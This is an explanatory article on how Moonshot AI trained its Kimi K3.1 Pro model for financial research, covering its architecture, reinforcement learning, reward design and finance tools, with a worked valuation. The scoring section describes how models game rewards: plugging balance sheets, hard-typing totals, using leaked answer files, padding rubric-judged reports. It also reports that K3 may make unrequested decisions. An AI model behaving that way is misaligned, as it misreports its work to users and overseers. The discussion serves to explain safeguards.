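# Kimi K3.1 Pro and financial research: how Moonshot tuned its flagship model

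## What Moonshot released in October 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the flagship large language model of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, do programming and office work. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on Friday 23 October 2026. Chinese reports date the release to 24 October because it was already early morning in Beijing.

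Moonshot released two versions, the standard Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that Highspeed produces text two to three times as fast as the standard model and that Moonshot rates the two as equally capable. Both were available immediately on the Kimi chat site, in Kimi Work for office tasks and Kimi Code for programming, and through Moonshot's API, which lets other software send requests to the model. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to publish the full weights, the files others need to run the model themselves, by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they had been released.

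Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a single general model, which it made by training its July flagship, Kimi K3, further on tasks from "hundreds of downstream domains". The company put three areas of improvement first: financial research, coding and 3D modelling. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and commerce, said in the highlights of *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* (2026), a round-up of 29 October, that Moonshot had "tuned its flagship for financial research". "Tuned" is fair, since the training included finance, but the phrase leaves out coding and 3D modelling. Readers could take it to mean a separate finance product or a model narrowed to finance, when the same model is used to fix programs and to value companies.

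Moonshot's definition of finance also includes more than research. *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (邹, 2026), a Chinese launch report, lists the three internal finance tests on which the company compared K3.1 Pro with K3: financial modelling, financial research and business operations. Moonshot had already covered finance before October, when the change was in the amount of training. Its July launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, included examples of financial consulting, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the technical summary that goes with the weights, gave K3's results on finance tests such as CorpFin v2 and Finance Agent v2.

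### Moonshot and its earlier models

Yang Zhilin and colleagues founded Moonshot in 2023, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking*, an unofficial site about one of its earlier models. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, three of China's largest technology firms, and it raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion (Gordon, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). By October the valuation had reached about $50 billion and Moonshot was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

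Moonshot's current line of models began in July 2025 with Kimi K2, which had one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Kimi K2.5 followed in January 2026 and could handle images and video as well as text (Caixin Global, *Moonshot AI gets more into agents with new model*, 2026). Kimi K3 came out after K2.6, on 16 July 2026, with nearly three times as many parameters as K2. Gordon put the number at 2.7 trillion, while Moonshot gives 2.8 trillion. K3.1 Pro is the same size. The figure of three trillion in some reports is rounded up, as is Moonshot's own term, a "3T-class" model.

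K3.1 Pro came out during a busy fortnight for AI companies. The PYMNTS round-up led with Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon, which had just taken first place in a general ranking of models, and with OpenAI's decision to halve the price of its mid-tier model. In China the competition was mostly over cheap models. DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October, and MiniMax released M3.1 Flash less than 72 hours later. According to 凤凰网's *不到72小时，DeepSeek和MiniMax双双交卷，Flash集体挑战旗舰* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, "Flash" has usually meant giving up some ability for speed and a lower price, and both companies were trying to improve that trade-off. Both models are far smaller than Moonshot's. V4.1 Flash, first released in September, has 552 billion parameters, according to DeepSeek (2026), and M3.1 Flash has 428 billion, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter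 M3.1 Flash model* (2026). Moonshot instead used the label "Pro" for the first time. The business news outlet Caixin, in 财新网's *Kimi迭代3万亿参数大模型 首次推出Pro版本模型* (2026), took the label as a sign that Moonshot was leaving room for a cheaper K3.1 model later.

### How the model works

Language models handle text as tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. At each step, the model uses all the tokens so far to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The parameters are the numbers in that calculation. More parameters generally let a model store more knowledge and pick up subtler patterns, but they also increase the computation needed for every token.

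A mixture-of-experts design holds down this expense. Much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* technical summary, K3's router selects 16 of 896 experts per token, and every token also passes through two more. About 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or just under 4%, are therefore active at a time. TechNode gives the same totals for K3.1 Pro. Training determines how the experts divide the work, and the division need not match human subjects such as accounting or chemistry, so "tuned for financial research" does not mean that Moonshot added a finance expert.

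The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the question, any documents and its own work so far. K3.1 Pro's window is one million tokens. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a profile by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, equates that with about 1,500 A4 pages. Several annual reports would fit, which matters for work that compares documents, but the model may still fail to find the right line in them.

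Long documents also take a lot of computation to process. In a standard "full attention" layer, the model relates each token to every earlier one, so the computation grows much faster than the length of the text. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with sparse ones, which relate each token to only some of the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro therefore differs from K3 in part of its structure as well as its training.

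That training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of general text. *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives a figure of 15.5 trillion tokens for K2. The model learns grammar, facts and what an annual report looks like. Post-training then makes it better at tasks. A large part of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts its parameters towards the attempts that score well. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot started from K3 instead of pretraining a new model, and used much more computing power on post-training. Most of K3.1 Pro's general accounting knowledge therefore presumably comes from K3, and the October gains should lie mainly in how it carries out tasks.

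Much of this work uses an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as web search, program code and spreadsheets. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, detects when that text is a request for a tool, runs the search or calculation, and returns the result to the model as more text. 凤凰网 describes the same cycle of interpreting the task, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. This is useful in finance because a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic that a language model would otherwise have to predict digit by digit.

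Anyone with enough hardware can run such an agent on their own machines if the model has open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters for download. Users can also train the model further. Developers usually do not publish the training data with the weights, so outsiders can inspect and run the model but cannot reproduce its training.

### What financial research consists of

To work out what a listed company is worth, an analyst finds the relevant figures, reconciles them where they disagree, builds a forecast or a valuation, and writes a note that others can check. An article on the Chinese finance portal Jrj (金融界), *月之暗面发布新一代开源大模型，总参数2.8万亿、开源模型智能指数居首* (2026), gives much the same sequence for K3.1 Pro: retrieving material, checking data across documents, building a financial model and analysing earnings. The article carries a notice that AI generated it, so it is better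 evidence of how the launch was presented than of what the model can do.

The figures come mostly from filings, the reports that listed companies must submit to regulators. An analyst might need revenue, debt, cash flow and the number of shares, each from a different table. A model can take the right row from the wrong year, mistake thousands for millions, or misread a digit in a scanned page. It can also produce a plausible number when it fails to find the real one.

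Reconciling is necessary because two accurate documents often give different values for what looks like the same thing. A press release may lead with "adjusted" profit, which leaves out certain costs, while the audited accounts include them. A company may also restate last year's revenue after selling a division, so the old and new reports no longer agree. A model that takes one figure from each document may then calculate a growth rate from figures that aren't comparable. BankerToolBench, a test of finance agents on which MiniMax reported results for M3.1 Flash, covers consistency across documents as well as multi-step planning, compliance with business rules and the use of complex tools, according to 凤凰网.

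A valuation then turns the figures into an estimate of worth. One of the simplest methods treats a company as a stream of cash that grows at a steady rate for ever:

value = C / (r − g)

Here C is next year's cash flow, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the yearly growth rate. With a cash flow of $100 million, a required return of 9% and growth of 3%, the company is worth about $1.67 billion. Raising growth to 4% increases the value by a fifth, to $2 billion. A model can therefore go wrong even when its arithmetic is correct, by choosing a growth rate without evidence. It can also make mechanical mistakes in the spreadsheet, such as pointing a formula to the wrong cell, or typing a number where a formula should be, so that the result doesn't change when somebody changes an assumption.

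The note must give a source for each figure and a reason for each assumption, so that a colleague can retrace all of this. A model may cite a filing that does not contain the number, or state a conclusion more firmly than the valuation supports. If it revises the spreadsheet late in the task, the note may still contain the old result.

Mistakes at the start of this sequence are the hardest to see at the end. Confusing thousands with millions gives an absurd valuation, which someone will probably notice. Taking a cash flow of $92 million from the wrong year gives a value 8% too low, but every formula in the spreadsheet still works. A program can catch that error if it has the correct figure to compare with. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether 3% was a sensible growth rate. A developer who wants to train a model on financial work has to find a way to score both the cash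 flow and the growth rate.

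## How the model was trained for financial work

In pretraining, a model only predicts the next word of finished reports, so post-training gives it practice at producing reports itself.

Moonshot normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. According to *KIMI K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report on its January model, earlier Kimi models and in-house specialist models wrote candidate answers, and Moonshot checked them in several stages. Reinforcement learning comes next, and Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro mostly covers that stage.

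### The reinforcement learning loop

An RL environment consists of a task, the files and tools needed for it, and a way of scoring the result. The training software gives the same task to the model several times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. It may open the income statement first in one attempt and start with a web search in another. A grader scores each finished attempt, and the software compares the score with the average for the group. The software then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

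Take an invented task: build a spreadsheet that forecasts a manufacturer's revenue for three years, using its annual filing. The grader gives up to 0.3 for the correct starting revenue, 0.2 if the forecast changes when somebody changes the growth rate, and 0.5 for how well the filing supports the growth rates. Four attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | What the model produced | Score | Advantage |
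|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct starting revenue, working formulas, growth rates drawn from the order backlog | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 | +0.4 |
| B | Correct starting revenue, working formulas, 10% growth with hardly any reason given | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 | +0.1 |
| C | Previous year's revenue, working formulas, growth rates with some support | 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | −0.1 |
| D | Previous year's revenue, totals typed in by hand, little support | 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | −0.4 |

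An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, which is 0.5 here. Attempt B has a positive advantage despite its poorly supported growth rate because the group's average is low. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the update makes C's reasoning about growth slightly less likely along with its wrong starting figure. These distortions average out only over many tasks. If all four attempts had scored 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. A developer therefore needs tasks that the model gets right only some of the time.

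*KIMI K2.5* gives the calculation as a formula:

L(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ { Clip(ρⱼᵢ, α, β) · (r(x, yⱼ) − r̄(x)) − τ (log ρⱼᵢ)² } ]

ρⱼᵢ = πθ(yⱼᵢ | x, earlier tokens of yⱼ) / πold(yⱼᵢ | x, earlier tokens of yⱼ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a task, and E is the average over the tasks in the training collection.
- yⱼ is the j-th of K attempts at the task, and yⱼᵢ is the i-th token of that attempt. The sums run over all attempts and all their tokens.
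- N is the total number of tokens that the model generated in the batch.
- θ stands for the model's parameters. πθ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a token, and πold is the probability from the version that made the attempts. ρⱼᵢ is the ratio of the two.
- r(x, yⱼ) is the attempt's score and r̄(x) is the average score of the K attempts, so the difference is the advantage.
- α and β are the limits within which a token's ratio may move, and τ is a positive number that sets the strength of a penalty.

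Suppose the old version gave a 20% chance to the token that opened the table of orders in attempt A. If an update raises that to 25%, the ratio is 1.25, and the token contributes 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 to the first term instead of 0.4. The second term subtracts more as the ratio moves further from 1 in either direction, which discourages large changes based on a few attempts. Once a token's ratio leaves the permitted range, the software stops learning from that token. Moonshot found this cut-off essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. The company calls L a loss and describes minimising it, but L as printed rises when good attempts become more likely, so in practice the software must reverse the sign.

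Moonshot has not published the corresponding formula for K3.1 Pro. Andreas Maier (2026) pointed out in the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* that the October announcement was a launch post, not a technical report.

For K3, Moonshot also used RL to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an article on the K3 report. It then merged their abilities into a single model by having that model attempt tasks itself and rewarding each token according to how likely the matching specialist model was to choose that token. Finance was not one of the three fields, so any finance tasks presumably fell under general or agentic training. It is unknown whether Moonshot used this method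 for K3.1 Pro.

### Scoring financial work

A program can check whether a figure matches the filing and whether a balance sheet's assets equal its liabilities plus equity. Checks like these can serve as rule-based rewards, which Moonshot used for K2.5 wherever a task had a verifiable solution.

A model can still earn these rewards without doing the work. It can make a balance sheet balance by adding an "other assets" line equal to the gap. It can type the expected total into a cell that should contain a formula, or find the answer in a file the task's designer forgot to remove. The designer then has to add checks, such as tracing each line to the filing or changing an input to see whether the total changes.

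Moonshot has guarded against this kind of reward gaming outside finance. When training K2.5 to divide work among helper agents, it rewarded the model for starting them, but warned that the model could collect this reward by starting many helpers without dividing the task sensibly. It therefore added a reward for finished subtasks and gradually reduced both rewards to zero. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes penalties in K3's training for reusing stored inputs or lowering numerical precision in tasks on speeding up programs for graphics chips. Web development projects scored zero if the model faked the product. Moonshot has not described equivalent safeguards for spreadsheets or valuations.

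Partial credit can also be a poor fit for finance. When K2.5 was trained to read text in images, its reward depended on how many characters differed between its answer and the correct one. A model that misreads 1,234 as 1,284 in a scanned table has four of the five characters right and could score about 0.8 on such a scale. That is reasonable for a paragraph of text, but a misread revenue figure should probably score zero.

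Forecasts raise a different problem, since nobody can check a three-year forecast for three years. Even then, the outcome is an unreliable measure of the forecast's quality. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may be correct and a well-supported forecast may be wrong. Training only on outcomes may therefore reinforce shortcuts.

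The usual alternative is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second language model applies to the finished work. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, calculates the reward as a weighted average:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the importance weight of criterion k, and sₖ is the judge's mark for it, rescaled from 0–4 to 0–1. Suppose a research note earns 3 out of 4 for supporting its growth rate, with weight 3, and 4 out of 4 for naming the main risks, with weight 1. Its rubric reward is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 1) / 4, or about 0.81.

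*DEEPRUBRIC* gives this average a weight of 0.5 in the total reward, format and citation quality 0.2 each, and tool use 0.1. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, a report with full marks for format, citations and tool use could fail every criterion of substance and still earn 0.5. If the other attempts in its group scored lower, training would make such reports more common.

A model can game a rubric because the judge sees the text and may not check the facts and sources behind it. The model could score well by listing every standard risk, whether or not it applies to the company, or by attaching a citation to each sentence if the judge doesn't open the sources. Moonshot says the judging models for K2.5 assess qualities such as helpfulness, suitable detail, attractive presentation and strict instruction following. None of these concerns whether a figure is true, which Moonshot left to the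 verified rewards. It also used several alternative rubrics so that the model could not tailor its answers to just one.

Another safeguard is to test the rubric before training on it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes this for document search in financial services. Experts explain why one rewritten search query works better than another, and the researchers turn the explanations into a rubric, then compare its scores with held-out expert judgements. This takes little expert time, but it covers only the search step, where experts are likely to agree more easily than on a fair growth rate.

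Most financial tasks need both kinds of scoring. The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model for the finance industry whose training used explicit rules to score calculations and a language model to score meaning and logic. Training combined both methods to score commentary on financial reports. In the invented forecast above, the first 0.5 of the score comes from rules and the rest from judgement, where an error is harder to notice.

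### What Moonshot changed for K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was already training models in this way. *KIMI K2* (2025) describes a joint RL stage in which the model practised in real and synthetic environments. Moonshot also calls the additional RL for K3.1 Pro "joint", meaning that one model practises hundreds of fields together. The company says that it improved its RL software, long-context inference, training efficiency, sandboxes, scheduling and checks on environment quality. It also says that extra RL computing power now gives "stable, predictable returns", but it published no curve of results against computing power to support this.

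Sandboxes are virtual computers in which the model can run code and edit files without affecting anything else. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot created more than 51 million of them during K3's training and evaluation. A sandbox can be idle for about 98% of its lifetime while the model generates output, so Moonshot's system pauses it and can restart it in 49 milliseconds. The system can also copy a finished sandbox so that a grader can test the work without altering the original. For example, the grader could change the growth rate in a spreadsheet and check whether the valuation changes too.

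Scheduling matters because some attempts take far longer than others. Looking up one figure may take a minute, while a full valuation may involve hundreds of steps. In K3's training, Moonshot stopped generating once a set share of the attempts had finished and resumed the others in the next round. By then the model had changed, so different versions of it had produced parts of the same resumed attempt. The penalty on the ratio ρ helps keep this mismatch from destabilising training.

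Quality checks are especially relevant to finance, where an answer key can easily be wrong. For example, a key may list last year's revenue as first reported, even though the company has since restated it. The training software cannot detect this error, so it would reward a model for giving the original figure instead of the restated one, and training with more computing power would only reinforce the mistake. Moonshot says it built a shared platform for such checks, but it has not said what the platform tests or how many tasks it rejected.

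### Handling long documents

A financial task may fill much of the context window with filings before the model writes anything, and RL multiplies the computation required by the number of attempts. K3's design reduces this computation. Of its 93 attention layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of a record of every earlier token. As each new token arrives, the layer lets some of the memory fade, removes old information that conflicts with the new, and adds the new information.

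Such a memory cannot keep every figure from several annual reports, so the other 24 layers use full attention, which can go back to an exact token, such as a number in a distant footnote. Based on the per-token figures in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the combined design needs about 28 gigabytes of memory for a million-token document, compared with about 107 gigabytes if all 93 layers used K3's form of full attention. The combined design is also faster. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi Delta Attention increased output speed up to sixfold at a million tokens in Kimi Linear, a smaller experimental model.

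The evidence that K3 can use all this text is encouraging but limited. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Moonshot AI reported 91.2% when the software condensed the context after 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when it kept the full text. It is easier to confirm that a model found a fact on the web than that it chose the right row among ten similar tables. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examines a known weakness in which models direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of content. Moonshot's report covers a million tokens but gives only benchmark scores, which don't show whether K3 has this weakness at that length.

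K3's results also may not hold for K3.1 Pro. In K3, full-attention layers look up exact figures, and K3.1 Pro replaces some of them with sparse layers. The sparse layers reduce the compute needed for long attempts, which would help with RL, but they could miss a figure if they select the wrong earlier tokens. Moonshot has not published a comparison of the two designs on financial documents.

### Why joint training may help

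Much of the work in a financial task relies on general skills. Building a valuation resembles programming because spreadsheet cells depend on one another and one wrong reference can spoil the result. Finding a filing requires search, and comparing two requires careful reading. A model that learns to test its code after each change may also learn to recalculate a spreadsheet after each edit.

K2.5 provides some evidence for this kind of transfer. Moonshot trained it with RL on visual tasks, including counting objects and reading charts and documents, and then tested it on text alone. Its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts. Moonshot says that practice in extracting structured information made the model less uncertain on similar text questions. The gains are modest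 and none of the tests was about finance, but reading tables and answering questions about long documents are part of an analyst's work.

Unwanted habits can transfer too. Moonshot AI warned in July that K3's training on long, difficult tasks could lead it to make unexpected decisions for the user when a request was ambiguous. In a valuation, it might choose adjusted profit over audited profit without asking. By contrast, QianfanHuijin's developers trained their model on simulated conversations in which it had to clarify the request and obtain missing information before calling a tool.

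Joint training also makes it hard to say what caused an improvement in finance. It could have come from the finance tasks, the coding tasks, or the larger amount of training. To separate these effects, Moonshot would have to train a second copy of the model with equal computing power but no finance tasks, and it has not reported doing so. Its statement that K3.1 Pro improved in every field is compatible with all three explanations.

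Besides RL, the new attention layers may have made a difference, and so may mid-training, a stage of further training on selected text between pretraining and post-training. Moonshot said it had removed cybersecurity data from both mid-training and RL. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, concluded that K3.1 Pro was probably not just K3 with more RL. If Moonshot did repeat part of mid-training, it may also have added new financial text at that stage.

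### Other ways to make a finance model

Bloomberg tried a much more expensive approach in 2023. It pretrained its own 50-billion-parameter model, BloombergGPT, on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Most of the financial text came from Bloomberg's archive, which few other companies could match. Moonshot pretrained K2 on about 22 times as many tokens in total. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 came out the same month as BloombergGPT, and later that year it did better on several tests of financial questions and text classification. A company that pretrains its own specialist model has to pay for pretraining again whenever general models overtake it.

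Later developers more often added financial training to a general model. The simplest method is fine-tuning on examples. A bank can collect good research notes and train a model to write similar ones, which works well for house style and standard formats. But a finished note rarely records the failed attempts and checks behind it, so the model may learn the style without learning to verify the figures. Examples can also be too narrow. Moonshot found that K2.5 generalised less well when its supervised fine-tuning included human-designed examples of visual tasks than when it used text examples alone. QianfanHuijin's developers also used RL, first for reasoning, then tool use, then a mixture of financial and general tasks.

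The cheapest option is to leave the model unchanged and give it better tools. *FinanceHarness* (2026) directly compares this with training the model. It built financial research software around an existing model, tested it on its own benchmark, FinanceGym, and then trained the model with RL on 172 machine-made tasks. A rubric determined 60% of the reward, and a language model's judgement of coherence, evidence and working method determined the rest. With the same software, the trained model scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than the untrained one.

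That result is a reason to be cautious about the word "tuned", since much of the benefit to a user may come from the software around a model. RL may still be useful for finance. The training set was tiny by Moonshot's standards, and the developers treated the experiment as a refinement and left broader training to later work. RL can also teach a model when to use its tools. For *Kimi Researcher*, a research agent from 2025, Moonshot designed tasks that a model could not solve, or could solve only very inefficiently, without particular tools.

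### What Moonshot has not disclosed

Moonshot has not published the finance tasks it used for K3.1 Pro or said how many there were, so readers cannot tell whether the model practised mainly on looking up figures, which is easy to score, or on complete valuations. The company has not disclosed finance's share of the training either. An equal division among hundreds of fields would give each less than 1%, but finance probably received more because Moonshot put it among its top three.

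It is also unknown whether Moonshot used rules, language models or human experts as graders. Each would leave different weaknesses, so knowing which were used would help a buyer decide where to check the output. Moonshot describes the computing power only as "substantially larger" and gives no figure for K3 or K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot's internal finance tests are harder to interpret because the company has not said how far they differ from the tasks K3.1 Pro was trained on. If the two share templates or graders, part of the improvement could come from familiarity with the format. FinanceHarness, by contrast, states that its 172 training tasks were kept separate from the benchmark.

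## How Kimi carries out a financial research task

A language model can be trained to value companies, but it still needs current figures, a spreadsheet and somewhere to run calculations, all of which come from outside the model. Moonshot launched its main set of finance tools on 17 September 2026, five weeks before it released K3.1 Pro. Someone who uses K3.1 Pro in the Kimi Work app therefore relies on both the model and a separate package of data connections, written instructions and file tools.

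When judging Kimi's results, it helps to distinguish what the data connections provide from what the model does itself. If a research note contains yesterday's share price, that is mostly due to the data connection, because a weaker model could have fetched the same number. If the note points out that a company has changed last year's revenue figure, the model probably had to find this in a footnote. Anyone who downloads the K3.1 Pro weights gets the model's ability to do this, but not the data connections.

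The model also needs a compatible harness. Moonshot AI trained K3 with all its earlier reasoning in view, and warned in July that its output could become "highly unstable" if a harness left some of that reasoning out. The same could happen if a user switched to K3 in the middle of a session with another model. K3.1 Pro may well share this weakness, since it is K3 with further training. If so, a bank that connects the model to its own software could get worse work from it than an analyst who uses Moonshot's apps.

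### The September finance package

Moonshot's announcement, which 张, in *Kimi金融行业方案来了！中信、中金等数十家机构已落地*, reprints, describes more than ten data sources, nine finance "skills" and five compliance and security measures.

The commercial data comes from providers such as Wind and East Money in China and S&P Global in the United States, and the news comes from Cailianshe and Caixin. Tianyancha adds Chinese company registrations and court cases. Kimi's *Plugins*, the documentation for the programming tool Kimi Code, also lists public sources, including EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings; FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's collection of economic statistics; and data from the World Bank, the IMF and the OECD. Some of these connections are older than the package. Caixin (2025) announced in May of that year that Kimi would use its articles to answer finance questions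 and link to them in the answers.

A skill is a set of written instructions that the harness gives the model for a particular kind of work. Moonshot developed the nine finance skills with analysts, fund managers and investment bankers:

- **Institutional financial modelling** produces Excel models with assumptions that the user can change.
- **Institutional research report** produces long reports on companies or industries.
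- **Institutional PPT** produces slide decks, for example for an investment committee.
- **Animated financial charts** presents data as moving graphics.
- **Earnings review** comments on a company's latest results.
- **Consensus map** deals with the forecasts that analysts have published for a company.
- **Portfolio review** looks back at how a set of investments has done.
- **Holdings morning report** gives a daily update on the investments a user owns.
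- **HK IPO Lens** covers companies that are listing in Hong Kong.

Skills don't change the model's parameters. The Kimi Code documentation gives a small example of the same idea, a saved command that asks for a stock's latest financials and a summary of revenue, profit and key risks. When the user types the command followed by TSLA, the software inserts Tesla's ticker into the request and sends it to the model. A professional skill is longer and sets out the steps of the analysis and the form of the finished product. It can tell the model to compare results with forecasts, but the model still has to find the right forecast.

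The five compliance measures are less finished than the skills. They belong to a "risk assessment gateway", software that checks what passes between a financial institution and the agent. Moonshot was still building it in September with CSC Financial (中信建投), a large Chinese securities firm. The gateway is meant to do the following:

1. **Classify data.** The institution decides how sensitive each kind of data is and what may leave its systems. The gateway checks requests, attachments and tool results against those rules.
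2. **Protect personal information.** The gateway removes, masks or blocks personal details that the model does not need for the task.
3. **Authorise each use of a tool.** The gateway blocks database queries and other actions for which the user or agent has no permission.
4. **Support checking by people.** The output shows sources, dates and points that still need confirmation. Staff review it, and the institution's usual approval process still makes the decision.
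5. **Keep an audit trail.** The system stores the task, its data sources, the gateway's decisions and the tool calls together, so that somebody can retrace the work later.

Moonshot made the nine skills and the data plugins available to everyone on the Kimi site, but not the gateway. An analyst with an ordinary account therefore gets the data without the automatic checks on what leaves the firm. Those checks matter because even a query can be confidential. If a bank is secretly advising on a takeover, a burst of requests about the target could reveal the deal. A help page, also called *Plugins*, explains that outside companies set their own rules for data sent to their plugins, and recommends reading them before granting access.

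### From a request to a finished note

Suppose an analyst asks for a two-page note on Arden, an invented American pump maker. Arden's financial year ends on 31 March, and the company has just published its results for July to September 2026. The note should explain the results and update the valuation.

The harness sends the model this request with descriptions of the available tools and, if the analyst has chosen a skill, the text of that skill. The earnings review skill would suit this task. The model then writes a plan: get the results announcement and the full filing, find the figures for the same quarter a year earlier, compare revenue with analysts' forecasts, update the spreadsheet and write the note. The analyst can name a plugin or let Kimi choose, and Kimi's reply shows which plugin it is using.

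The model gets most of its data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to data sources and tools. Each source has a program called an MCP server, which lists the requests it accepts. To get Arden's revenue, the model names the tool, the company and the period, and the server looks up the figure in its database. Because every server uses the same format, a developer can add another database without rewriting the harness. According to the Kimi Work product page, users can also connect their own accounts this way.

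MCP standardises how a figure is delivered, not whether it is the right one. A commercial database may also adjust companies' accounts to a standard layout so that users can compare them, and its "operating profit" can then differ from the one in the filing. The Kimi Code plugin offers both annual reports and standardised figures for US companies, so the model should keep track of which it has used.

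Next the model reads the filing, because the explanations are often in the notes to the accounts. In Arden's notes, it finds that the company sold its valve division in the spring and restated last year's revenue without it. This filing would fit easily into the context window, but larger projects do not. For a history of the specialised AI chip industry, Moonshot says K3 worked through more than 11,000 pages, including 87 quarterly reports, with over 2,800 web searches and page fetches. That is about seven times what the window holds, so the model must have worked with only part of the material at a time and relied on notes, files or repeated searches for the rest.

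The model then writes code or spreadsheet formulas to do the arithmetic. According to Kimi's help page on its office tools, Kimi Sheets can build forecasts and valuations from plain-language requests and deliver them as Excel files. The finished note can be a Word file, a PDF or a web page. In some of Kimi's web reports, readers can adjust the assumptions with sliders.

Last, the model attaches sources to its figures. 凤凰网's *月之暗面推出Kimi金融行业解决方案* (2026) reports that users can trace key figures obtained through MCP to their sources. Arden's revenue, debt and number of shares can each have a source link. Its growth rate needs two links and a calculation. The return that investors require is a judgement, so it can't be sourced in the same way, and a link next to it could make it look more certain than it is.

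Kimi's data plugin can only read information, so it cannot place trades. Another plugin, Computer Use, lets the agent click and type in desktop programs. Moonshot advises against using it for payments, account changes or publishing, so the analyst should handle publishing. Moonshot recommends giving the agent a task only if the user can check the result and undo the action, and if a mistake would do little harm.

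### A worked valuation

To value Arden, the model forecasts the cash that the business will produce for three years and applies the earlier steady-growth formula to the years after that. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the model divides each year's cash flow by the return investors could have earned in the meantime:

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + T/(1 + r)³

T = C₃ × (1 + g) / (r − g)

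value per share = (V − D) / S

- C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the free cash flows in the three forecast years, meaning the cash left after running costs and investment.
- r and g are again the required return and the steady growth rate, here 9% and 3%.
- T is the value, at the end of the third year, of all later cash flows.
- V is the value of the whole business today.
- D is net debt, which is borrowings minus cash. Arden's is $400 million.
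- S is the number of shares, here 100 million.

Arden had revenue of $2,000 million in the year to March 2026, excluding the valve division. Revenue in the latest quarter was $540 million, up 8% from a restated $500 million a year earlier. For simplicity, the model assumes that revenue keeps growing at this rate for three years and that 10% of it becomes free cash flow.

| Year to March | Revenue ($m) | Free cash flow ($m) | Value today ($m) |
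|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2,160 | 216 | 198 |
| 2028 | 2,333 | 233 | 196 |
| 2029 | 2,519 | 252 | 195 |
| All later years | | 4,325 (T) | 3,340 |

The business is worth about $3,929 million. Subtracting the debt leaves $3,529 million, or $35.29 a share. About 85% of the business's value comes from the years after 2029, which the model did not forecast individually.

The model could make a mistake with one of the inputs. Some companies and databases call the year to March 2026 "fiscal 2026" and others call it "fiscal 2025", so a request for the wrong label could return $1,800 million, the revenue for the year before. The model could also overlook the note about the valve division and compare the new $540 million with the $520 million that Arden first reported for last year's quarter, which would make growth appear to be 3.8%. Or it could assume that a table in millions was in thousands, and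 record the $400 million of debt as $0.4 million.

| Mistake | Number used | Value per share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $35.29 | |
| Wrong financial year | Starting revenue of $1,800m | $31.36 | −11% |
| Restatement overlooked | Growth of 3.8% | $31.14 | −12% |
| Wrong unit | Net debt of $0.4m | $39.28 | +11% |
| Restatement overlooked and wrong unit | Growth of 3.8%, net debt of $0.4m | $35.14 | −0.4% |

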